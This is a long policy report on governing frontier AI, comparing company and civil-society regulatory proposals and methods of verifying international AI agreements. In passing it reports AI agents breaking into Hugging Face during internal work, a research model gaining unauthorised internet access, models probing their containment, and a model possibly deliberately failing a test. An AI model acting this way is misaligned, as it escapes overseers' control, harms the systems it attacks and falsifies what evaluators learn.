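OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a permanent institution. Once CAISI had enough experts and computing power, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that OpenAI's paper came out on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

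CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes. The company would have to publish the findings and its response to them. It could still release the model after a bad result, but it would risk its reputation, and possibly penalties if it had neglected safeguards that the law required. Federal agencies would refuse to use models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation.

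OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties only as it gains the capacity for them, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Outside auditors would check each year whether large developers were following the rules. Other assessors, certified by CAISI, would periodically examine what a test before release can miss, including powerful models that only a company's own staff use. This part of the plan is stronger than the testing part because it covers internal use, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal work.

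The weakest provision would let a company release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware. Suppose the deadline were 90 days, each evaluation kept CAISI's only qualified team busy for 60, and three companies submitted models on the same day. The team would finish only one evaluation in time, and the other two companies could release their models without a completed evaluation. Less funding from Congress would therefore make CAISI less able to constrain companies.

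#### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. In his June essay he wrote that the release of a model that falls short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". He added that governments might need harsher measures if the strongest systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

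Anthropic (2026) turned the idea into a framework that month. It would cover developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, if they also train models with more than 10^25 operations. EU law presumes that models above that computing threshold pose systemic risk. These companies would test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse) and publish a risk report at least every six months.

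An independent evaluator would then see the unredacted report, work with the company's best models and publish its own view, including any disagreement. To keep companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, when the stakes are high, assign them at random.

A government agency could act on four grounds:

- The company hasn't produced a required report or evaluation.
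- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The agency's power would depend on options that Anthropic leaves to lawmakers. In the mildest version, the agency could act only by suing, and only on the four grounds, which don't include its own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model, the agency couldn't act even if its own experts disagreed. By contrast, an airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator itself has certified the design.

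Anthropic proposes these limits to guard against a government using safety powers to favour or punish a company. It has some reason to worry, since it lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the agency could act immediately and a court reviewed the order within days, companies would have much of the same protection, and a dangerous model would not stay on sale during a lawsuit. Anthropic's framework allows something similar for imminent catastrophic risks.

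The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework.

#### Licences and criminal liability

The day after the Council meeting, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He wants every country to license frontier AI both before development and before release. A company would have to guarantee that its system was controllable and safe. A company that couldn't meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market, and its executives could face criminal charges if the system caused significant harm.

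Barring a company from the market is the most practical of these penalties for a country without frontier developers of its own. It works best for countries with large markets, because a small country that shuts out a leading model may lose more than the company does. Criminal liability can punish people whom a fine on the company might not affect, but it would give executives a reason to hide incidents unless the law punished concealment more harshly than the original mistake.

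No test can support a literal guarantee, so a licensing authority would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as regulators of aircraft and medicines do.

Aguirre also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their successors. It is hard to say where this process starts, because AI already does some of the research at the leading companies. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute signed with other groups, offers a usable starting point in the limits on self-improvement that companies now set, measure and judge for themselves. Governments would use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts could verify. The statement would also let auditors, rather than companies, decide what to test and what to publish. An authority with power to enforce the rules would also cover models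 that companies use internally.

#### A moratorium

On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement. They wanted governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding agreement. They also wanted investors to stop funding such models and disclose their financial exposure.

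The signatories work on subjects such as labour rights, racial justice and the environment, and they object to more than the risk of catastrophe. They cite fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. Their five conditions for ending the moratorium are correspondingly broad:

- Independent assessors certify models against international safety and human rights standards, including tests of containment and shutdown.
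- Companies disclose their safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, with civil and criminal liability.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control.
- Critical sectors such as health and finance have strict controls on AI.

The moratorium's main advantage is that developers, who now gain from slow legislation, would want governments to finish the rules. But the conditions require new laws in many countries, so the halt could last for years. A country that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that complied. The signatories would also have to decide which models the halt covers. Their definition includes advanced or autonomous models with the potential for severe or widespread harm, which could include models already in everyday use.

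Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, is equally suspicious of the companies but asks for strict regulation and accountability for harm. Its director, Evan Greer, argues in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can distrust the industry's leaders and still believe them about the danger. That is also a sensible way to read the executives' speeches.

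#### What happens while nobody has decided

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | If the result is bad | If the review isn't finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company, with advice from CAISI | CAISI's tests | Published findings; possible penalties for neglected safeguards | The company may release after the deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The company's risk reports and an independent evaluator's review | Fines; a ban on further releases; limits on models in use | The company may release, but a missing review is a ground for action |
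| Aguirre's licences | Each country's licensing authority | The company's proof that the system is controllable and safe | No licence; exclusion from the market | No development or release |
| The moratorium | Governments, then independent regulators | Assessment against international standards | No certificate | No development or sale |

The last column probably matters most, because evaluators of frontier models will often be short of time. Under the companies' designs, a late review puts the public at risk, whereas licensing makes the company wait, which gives it a reason to cooperate and to want a well-funded regulator. But a slow or hostile authority could keep a harmless model off the market by doing nothing.

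The licensing rule seems better for the few models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A company can still release a model that was wrongly delayed, but the damage from releasing one too soon may be irreversible. This argument is weaker when a model also helps defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. A licensing authority would therefore need a way to give trusted users early access.

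### What authorities can already do

The European Union has the broadest written powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, working through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly concern models that companies offer in the EU, so they are much less suited to a research agent that a company runs only on its own computers.

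American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will add a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. The governor was about to sign the bill at the time. None of the three sets up an approval process for new models.

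The maximum fine affects whether a company has a reason to obey. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's largest possible fine would be €600 million. If the authority caught half of all violations, a violation would have to bring in more than €300 million to be worth the risk. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, that threshold would fall to $500,000, which a frontier company could easily earn by releasing a model slightly earlier.

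US states never passed stronger rules, so their ability to enforce them is untested. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, has provisions on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would check developers. DLA Piper notes that the draft would also override state rules that specifically regulate AI development.

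OpenAI has moved towards supporting stricter state rules. In September Lehane endorsed two California bills on outside assessors. One would designate qualified organisations, and the other would require AI auditors to register and show their independence. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills on its list, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

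#### Washington's improvised interventions

The federal government took the most forceful action of the summer without a law on frontier AI. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model with added safeguards. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the model suspended under an export-control directive. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

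Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes both actions as improvised and attributes them to fears about cyberattacks. The Trump administration publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, but some of its officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was no longer tenable.

These cases show that a government can stop a release in days. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. They don't specify which tests a model must pass, and a company can't prepare a safety case for an unpublished standard. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses this lack of a plan. A restriction on release also doesn't cover a company's internal tests.

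#### California's lawsuit

After that attack, a group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures and had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, even harder to audit. The same day, Lehane wrote that OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's activity, including its written reasoning. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could monitor Astra closely while limiting what outsiders see.

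California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions.

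Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, rejected the idea that anyone could "pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer, which answers the complaint about future risk better than the one about July.

The suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community, such as safety. Public nuisance law fits this case because it doesn't depend on SB 53's list of incidents, which state officials had said did not cover the attack. A judge who finds a nuisance can also order the defendant to end it, so California could in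 principle win court-supervised conditions on how OpenAI tests its agents.

A court may not accept the nuisance theory. California used nuisance law successfully against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. The OpenAI case began four months after the attack and could take years. Even a successful lawsuit would be a poor substitute for someone who can inspect a dangerous test before it starts.

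### Have the companies slowed down?

Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and wasn't trapped in a race. He and Amodei both promised to slow down when necessary, but their companies had released new models within about a week of calling for the industry to pace itself.

The releases don't prove that the promises were empty, because the companies had called for slowing when safeguards fall behind, and each could say that its new model was safe enough. But outsiders can't check whether a company has slowed down. To tell a real delay from a schedule with extra time built in, they would need to know what the company had planned to release and when.

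OpenAI's pauses are better evidence. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to an Axios report that month. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman spoke to the Council on the fourth day of the second pause. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

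OpenAI's September pause interrupted training, the work a frontier company values most, while no competitor had to stop. The pause lasted only 11 days and came after a failure. OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was fixed. Under a licensing system, an outside authority would have had to agree before training resumed.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. It urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Some companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The argument for this condition is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

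The institute campaigns for binding rules, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary ones fail, but a panel of seven outside experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade among nine companies, and OpenAI a C. This partly supports Amodei's claim to the industry's best safety record. But the panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect Anthropic's break-ins, which it began disclosing in July, or OpenAI's pauses.

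Both companies say they can't manage the risks alone. Amodei told the Council this by video, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI would stop work it couldn't make safe, but that the industry needed shared rules on when to stop. Many of their employees seem to agree. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 staff and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development.

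Existing law does little to hold a company to its promise. California makes a developer follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic's proposal would also have companies write their own frameworks and describe how they modify them. A company can therefore legally drop a commitment to pause before keeping it becomes expensive.

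## How could countries check each other's AI and each other's promises?

Countries can probably find most very large data centres, and they can trace most AI chips to an owner. They can't yet confirm what a rival's chips are computing, or what its models can do, without seeing the rival's secrets. A ban on AI-aided biological weapons would be even harder to check, because much of the forbidden work looks like ordinary medical research.

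Amodei asked the Council for progress on both subjects. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to start with narrow agreements, such as the ban on AI-made biological weapons. Eleven days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described how companies could prove they were keeping their commitments by giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they watch. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. They can tell the US government whether the company is keeping its commitments, but the Chinese government has little reason to believe an American evaluator, and the US government would be as wary of a Chinese one.

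Amodei's support for stronger measures depends on solving this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, included China and could be verified. The two positions are compatible if he thinks nobody can verify a pause today. He also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls, which give China a reason to hide any restricted chips it obtains.

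### Why AI is hard to inspect

AI models are trained in data centres, on chips that can also run finished models for customers. A data centre full of these chips is therefore not evidence of a violation.

A finished model is also easy to copy. A model made up of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive. Inspectors can be sure a missile is gone after watching it being cut up, but if they watch a company delete a model, other copies may still exist.

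A country might refuse an inspection to protect its secrets, even if it had broken no rule. To examine a model thoroughly, inspectors would want its weights, code and training data, which are what a competitor would most like to steal.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, says inspectors have two tasks. They have to check that a country has described its declared computing accurately, and that it has no large-scale computing it hasn't declared. A method that works well for one task may be useless for the other.

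### Counting chips

Nobody can copy a chip, and few companies can make advanced ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need.

At the factory, inspectors would record each new chip in a registry. Owners would report every transfer, and inspectors would check that each chip was in the data centre listed in the registry. A missing chip would be a warning even if nobody knew how it was being used.

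The registry would miss chips sold before it began. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it didn't look for smaller sites.

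Keeping such records needs little new technology, so chip counting is closer to ready than most other methods. But every important manufacturer would have to cooperate, including China's chipmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's registries.

### Why a large training run is visible

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more without permission. A developer secretly starts one, using chips that each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. The chips do useful work at 40% of that speed, and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The developer needs

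10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

These figures are illustrative, but they show the scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 32,000 would draw about 32 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible from space. In one test they cite, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

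The developer could try to stay below the visible range by using 8,000 chips for a year instead of 32,000 for 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that it could also split the work among several buildings. A registry would still show that thousands of chips were missing, so satellites and chip counts work better together.

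Training methods that need less computation are a more serious threat to this check. The next table uses the same illustrative chip, and its last column assumes that better methods reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations.

| Chips at one site | Power | What an observer sees | Time for the run today | Time with cheaper training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building | 289 days | 29 days |
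| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 7.9 years | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 7.9 years |

A site with 1,000 chips is no threat to the agreement today, because the training run would take almost eight years. If the run needed a tenth as much computation, the same site could finish it in under ten months. The site would be hard to identify from above because it would look like any other building with a lot of air conditioning.

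Governments could respond by lowering the limit to 10^25 operations, but then they would have to watch many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail. Even now, nobody can fully rule out that a government is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A million unaccounted-for chips as fast as those in the example could carry out about 30 such runs at once.

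### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the registry, look for signs of tampering, and install cameras and power meters. Visits at short notice make it harder to hide equipment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring by itself. Based on the 2023 estimate, inspecting every site above 10 megawatts four times a year would take roughly 1,300 to 5,300 visits. This is realistic, since the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 nuclear inspections a year. Inspecting every site above 0.1 megawatts as often would take an unrealistic 40,000 to 120,000 visits.

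Inspectors mostly can't tell what chips are being used for, because a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one running a chatbot. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests slowing the connections between chips. This would hinder large training runs, which need the chips to exchange results constantly, more than it would hinder serving customers. If inspectors still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This check is reliable, but the owner loses the use of the chips, and few countries would accept that for their best hardware unless they were badly frightened.

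### Checking records of computation

A developer can let others check its account of a training run without giving them the finished model. One version works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that nobody can alter the records later without being caught.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the run at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust.
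3. They check that each repeated part ends at the snapshot the developer saved.
4. They use power measurements to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, and compare it with the declared work.

The last step matters because a developer could give a perfectly honest account of one run while using spare capacity for another.

Random checks are more likely to catch large lies than small ones. Suppose the records cover 1,000 parts of the training and the developer has falsified ten. Inspectors who repeat 100 parts have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and repeating 300 raises the chance to about 97%. But repeating 300 parts means redoing 30% of the training, which for the 10^26 run would keep almost 10,000 chips busy for another 90 days.

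Chips could also produce records by signing a certificate for each piece of work they do, which would give the most direct view of their activity. But the inspectors would have to trust chips that the inspected country controls, and the makers' security record is poor. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the relevant features.

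A separate device on the network cables avoids some of this problem, and inspectors could add it to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device, so far only as a schematic design. It would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that both sides could later check the traffic against the declared work.

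None of these methods can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about, and a dishonest developer could design code and data to pass a partial check. In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that people could still get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but nobody had yet built many of the devices and tested them against attacks. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical skills together. Starting early makes sense because governments are unlikely to trust a device finished during a crisis.

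### Joint testing on secured machines

Records show how a developer made a model but not whether the model is dangerous. To find out, a country would want to run its own tests on a rival's model. But the rival wouldn't hand over the weights, and the country wouldn't reveal its test questions.

*Confidential computing* offers a way around this by letting testers test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. The developer and the testers each send encrypted material to a protected machine, which can use it only in a program that both sides have already read. The machine then releases a signed result, which might be just "pass" or "fail".

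The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. The basic method exists, but a pilot between a friendly government and a willing company is much easier than one between the United States and China. A hostile state would have the motive and the money to break into the machine. A safer option is a small group of computers that both countries physically guard, though they would first have to agree on who builds them.

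A secured test also can't prove that the tested model is the one the country uses. A dishonest developer could submit a weaker version, so the test must be paired with records linking the submitted weights to the real training run and to the system in use. The result also depends on the quality of the test, which a model may recognise or deliberately fail.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

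People can report violations that monitoring equipment misses, such as a secret data centre or an order to falsify records. A treaty could promise protection and a reward to anyone who reports a violation to an international body. Inspectors could also interview staff in private.

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden project, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. Real people influence one another, so a government that frightens one employee may silence the rest.

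Whistleblower programmes are among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. They are much less certain to work, especially in a country that can punish an employee's family. AI may also weaken them, because as AI systems do more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who could expose it.

Intelligence agencies can check on another country without its permission by combining satellite images with intercepted messages, hacked files and human sources. But they often can't show their evidence without revealing how they got it, so other governments have to trust them. They may also be wrong. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to banned weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, cites the strike as a warning about checking from a distance.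 The warning still applies, although he describes the suspected weapons as biological and the American accusation concerned nerve gas.

### The ban on biological weapons

Amodei's proposed agreement would add to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which binds 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The convention bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe depends on its purpose. Keeping one to develop a vaccine is legal, but keeping the same microbe without a peaceful purpose breaks international law.

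The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. These rules did not stop the Soviet Union, which helped to found the convention, from secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

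#### The failed protocol of 2001

Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to fill the gap. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them, and an international organisation would have investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and members have not agreed on a verification system since.

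In AI, as in biology, weak inspections miss violations and thorough ones reveal secrets. But AI may eventually be easier to verify, because a secured machine can test a model and release only a one-word result, while nobody has found a way to search a laboratory without looking around it.

In September 2025 Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his government would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel 2025, Carnegie Endowment). That system would use AI to check compliance with the convention, which is different from Amodei's proposal that countries check the AI itself. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a comment on the speech from the disarmament blog The Trench, objected that the promise lacked detail. Lower-level work on the convention continues. The UN's disarmament research institute has held discussions on how science can strengthen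 it, and *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava 2026) argues that new measures must cover risks from AI.

#### What the evidence of misuse shows

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first documented cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Google reported one incident of its own. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some but not all of the activity. In one case Claude answered because the research also had a legitimate purpose.

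The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the people in these cases as researchers developing weapons. NTI's wording is more careful and probably more accurate, since Anthropic had to guess people's intentions from their institution, country, efforts to hide their identity and type of work. The cases show that people make worrying requests and that some get answers, but not that anyone has built a weapon with AI.

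#### What an agreement on AI could add

An agreement could require every country to make companies that sell synthetic DNA confirm that each customer is legitimate and compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. An industry consortium has voluntarily screened orders this way since 2009. In June 2026 Amodei, Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and other technology leaders urged the US Congress to make screening compulsory, according to Hart (2026) and Ground News' *AI CEOs Urge Congress to Require DNA Screening for Bioweapons Risks*. Even with an American law, buyers could still order from a country without one, and an international rule could close that gap.

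Another advantage of screening is that a regulator can check it by placing test orders and seeing whether the seller refuses them. It also works no matter which AI model a customer used, or whether they used one at all.

Screening would complement tests and restrictions on the models themselves. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who wants only trusted researchers to have access to the most capable systems. Limiting access would work better for closed models than for open ones, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can take the copies back, and users can remove the safeguards.

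An agreement that covered only general-purpose chatbots would leave out AI tools built specifically for biology. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard Kennedy School report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), discusses the governance of these tools and of biological data.

#### Would governments agree?

Lewis thinks countries won't agree to such checks, because an agreement needs a shared sense of danger and neither China nor Russia seems willing to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He considers the UN the wrong place to begin because each additional country makes agreement harder. He also expects China to try to use any talks to slow American companies. He published this in August. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which weakens his point about willingness a little.

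Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker. These risks may deter a government, but they are less likely to deter a terrorist who doesn't care about them. He also understates the record of biological attacks, since letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

Stopping private groups is the easier goal, because governments can agree on it without proving that they have no weapons programmes themselves. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls biological misuse by such groups a logical starting point for Chinese and American cooperation. DNA screening and tests of public models would serve that goal, but they would do little about a government that trained a secret model for its own laboratories. Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea are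 still developing biological weapons. Another obstacle, according to NTI, is that China could see an American lead in AI as a threat and become more suspicious of American biology too.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Altman and many others have pointed to the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI. Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Each country declares its nuclear material, and the agency measures, seals and films it, and visits to check that none has disappeared.

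The best argument for the comparison is that this system started small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that in the late 1950s and early 1960s it applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. By 2025, 178 of the 193 UN members belonged to the agency, and its inspections had become extensive and intrusive. An AI agency could likewise begin by counting chips in the largest data centres and add other checks as the technology matured. Chips suit this approach because they are physical objects made in a few factories.

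The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker for quantities. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a more skilled weapons program can't reduce that amount much. But the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls whenever researchers find a better training method, so AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller numbers of chips.

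*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a different objection. Checking what an AI system can do requires comparable ability, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. This is true of skills that a model hides or that testers don't know how to draw out, but less so when anyone can see the result, such as when a model breaks into a practice network.

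The IAEA's record is mixed. Its inspectors didn't find Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that exposing the Iraqi and Iranian programmes depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or an ally. Defenders of the IAEA model reply that inspections have still made cheating slower and riskier, and that most countries without nuclear weapons have never tried to build any.

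Fairness is also a problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five permanent members of the Security Council keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. If AI inspections copied this system exactly, they would cover nearly every country except the United States and China, the two that most need checking. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also warns that poorer countries could have verification equipment in their data centres but no say in how it is run.

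The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are therefore a closer precedent for Washington and Beijing. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors were stationed for 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what left the gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Similar inspections at chip factories would not require access to anyone's models. New START, a later treaty, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two governments no longer allowed inspections, even though inspectors still knew how to count warheads.

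## What is the danger of AI concentrating power in too few hands?

Whoever controls the strongest AI could dominate a country or an economy without needing the soldiers, officials and employees who can refuse to help today. Altman told the Security Council that this was one of the two main dangers of AI. Amodei said much less about it there, although he had written about it at length in January.

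Most of the measures Altman and Amodei requested would make AI safer without changing who controls it. At both of their companies, a small group has that control.

### What Altman and Amodei said about power

Altman said that increasingly capable AI systems could "concentrate power in too few hands", Open Magazine reported. He told the Council that "no one person or company or country" should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, as Stanciuc quotes. The other danger he named was losing control of the future to AI itself.

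The principle applies to OpenAI and the United States as much as to their rivals, but it is vague about what counts as imposing a worldview. It clearly covers a general who uses AI to overthrow a government, and it might also cover a company whose chatbot gives a billion people the same answer about religion.

Altman had been warning about concentrated power all year. In New Delhi in February, he said that putting all AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety, according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*. He preferred to give people the tools and accept some downsides. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, he pledged that OpenAI would resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few", as quoted in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman* (Shubham,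 2026).

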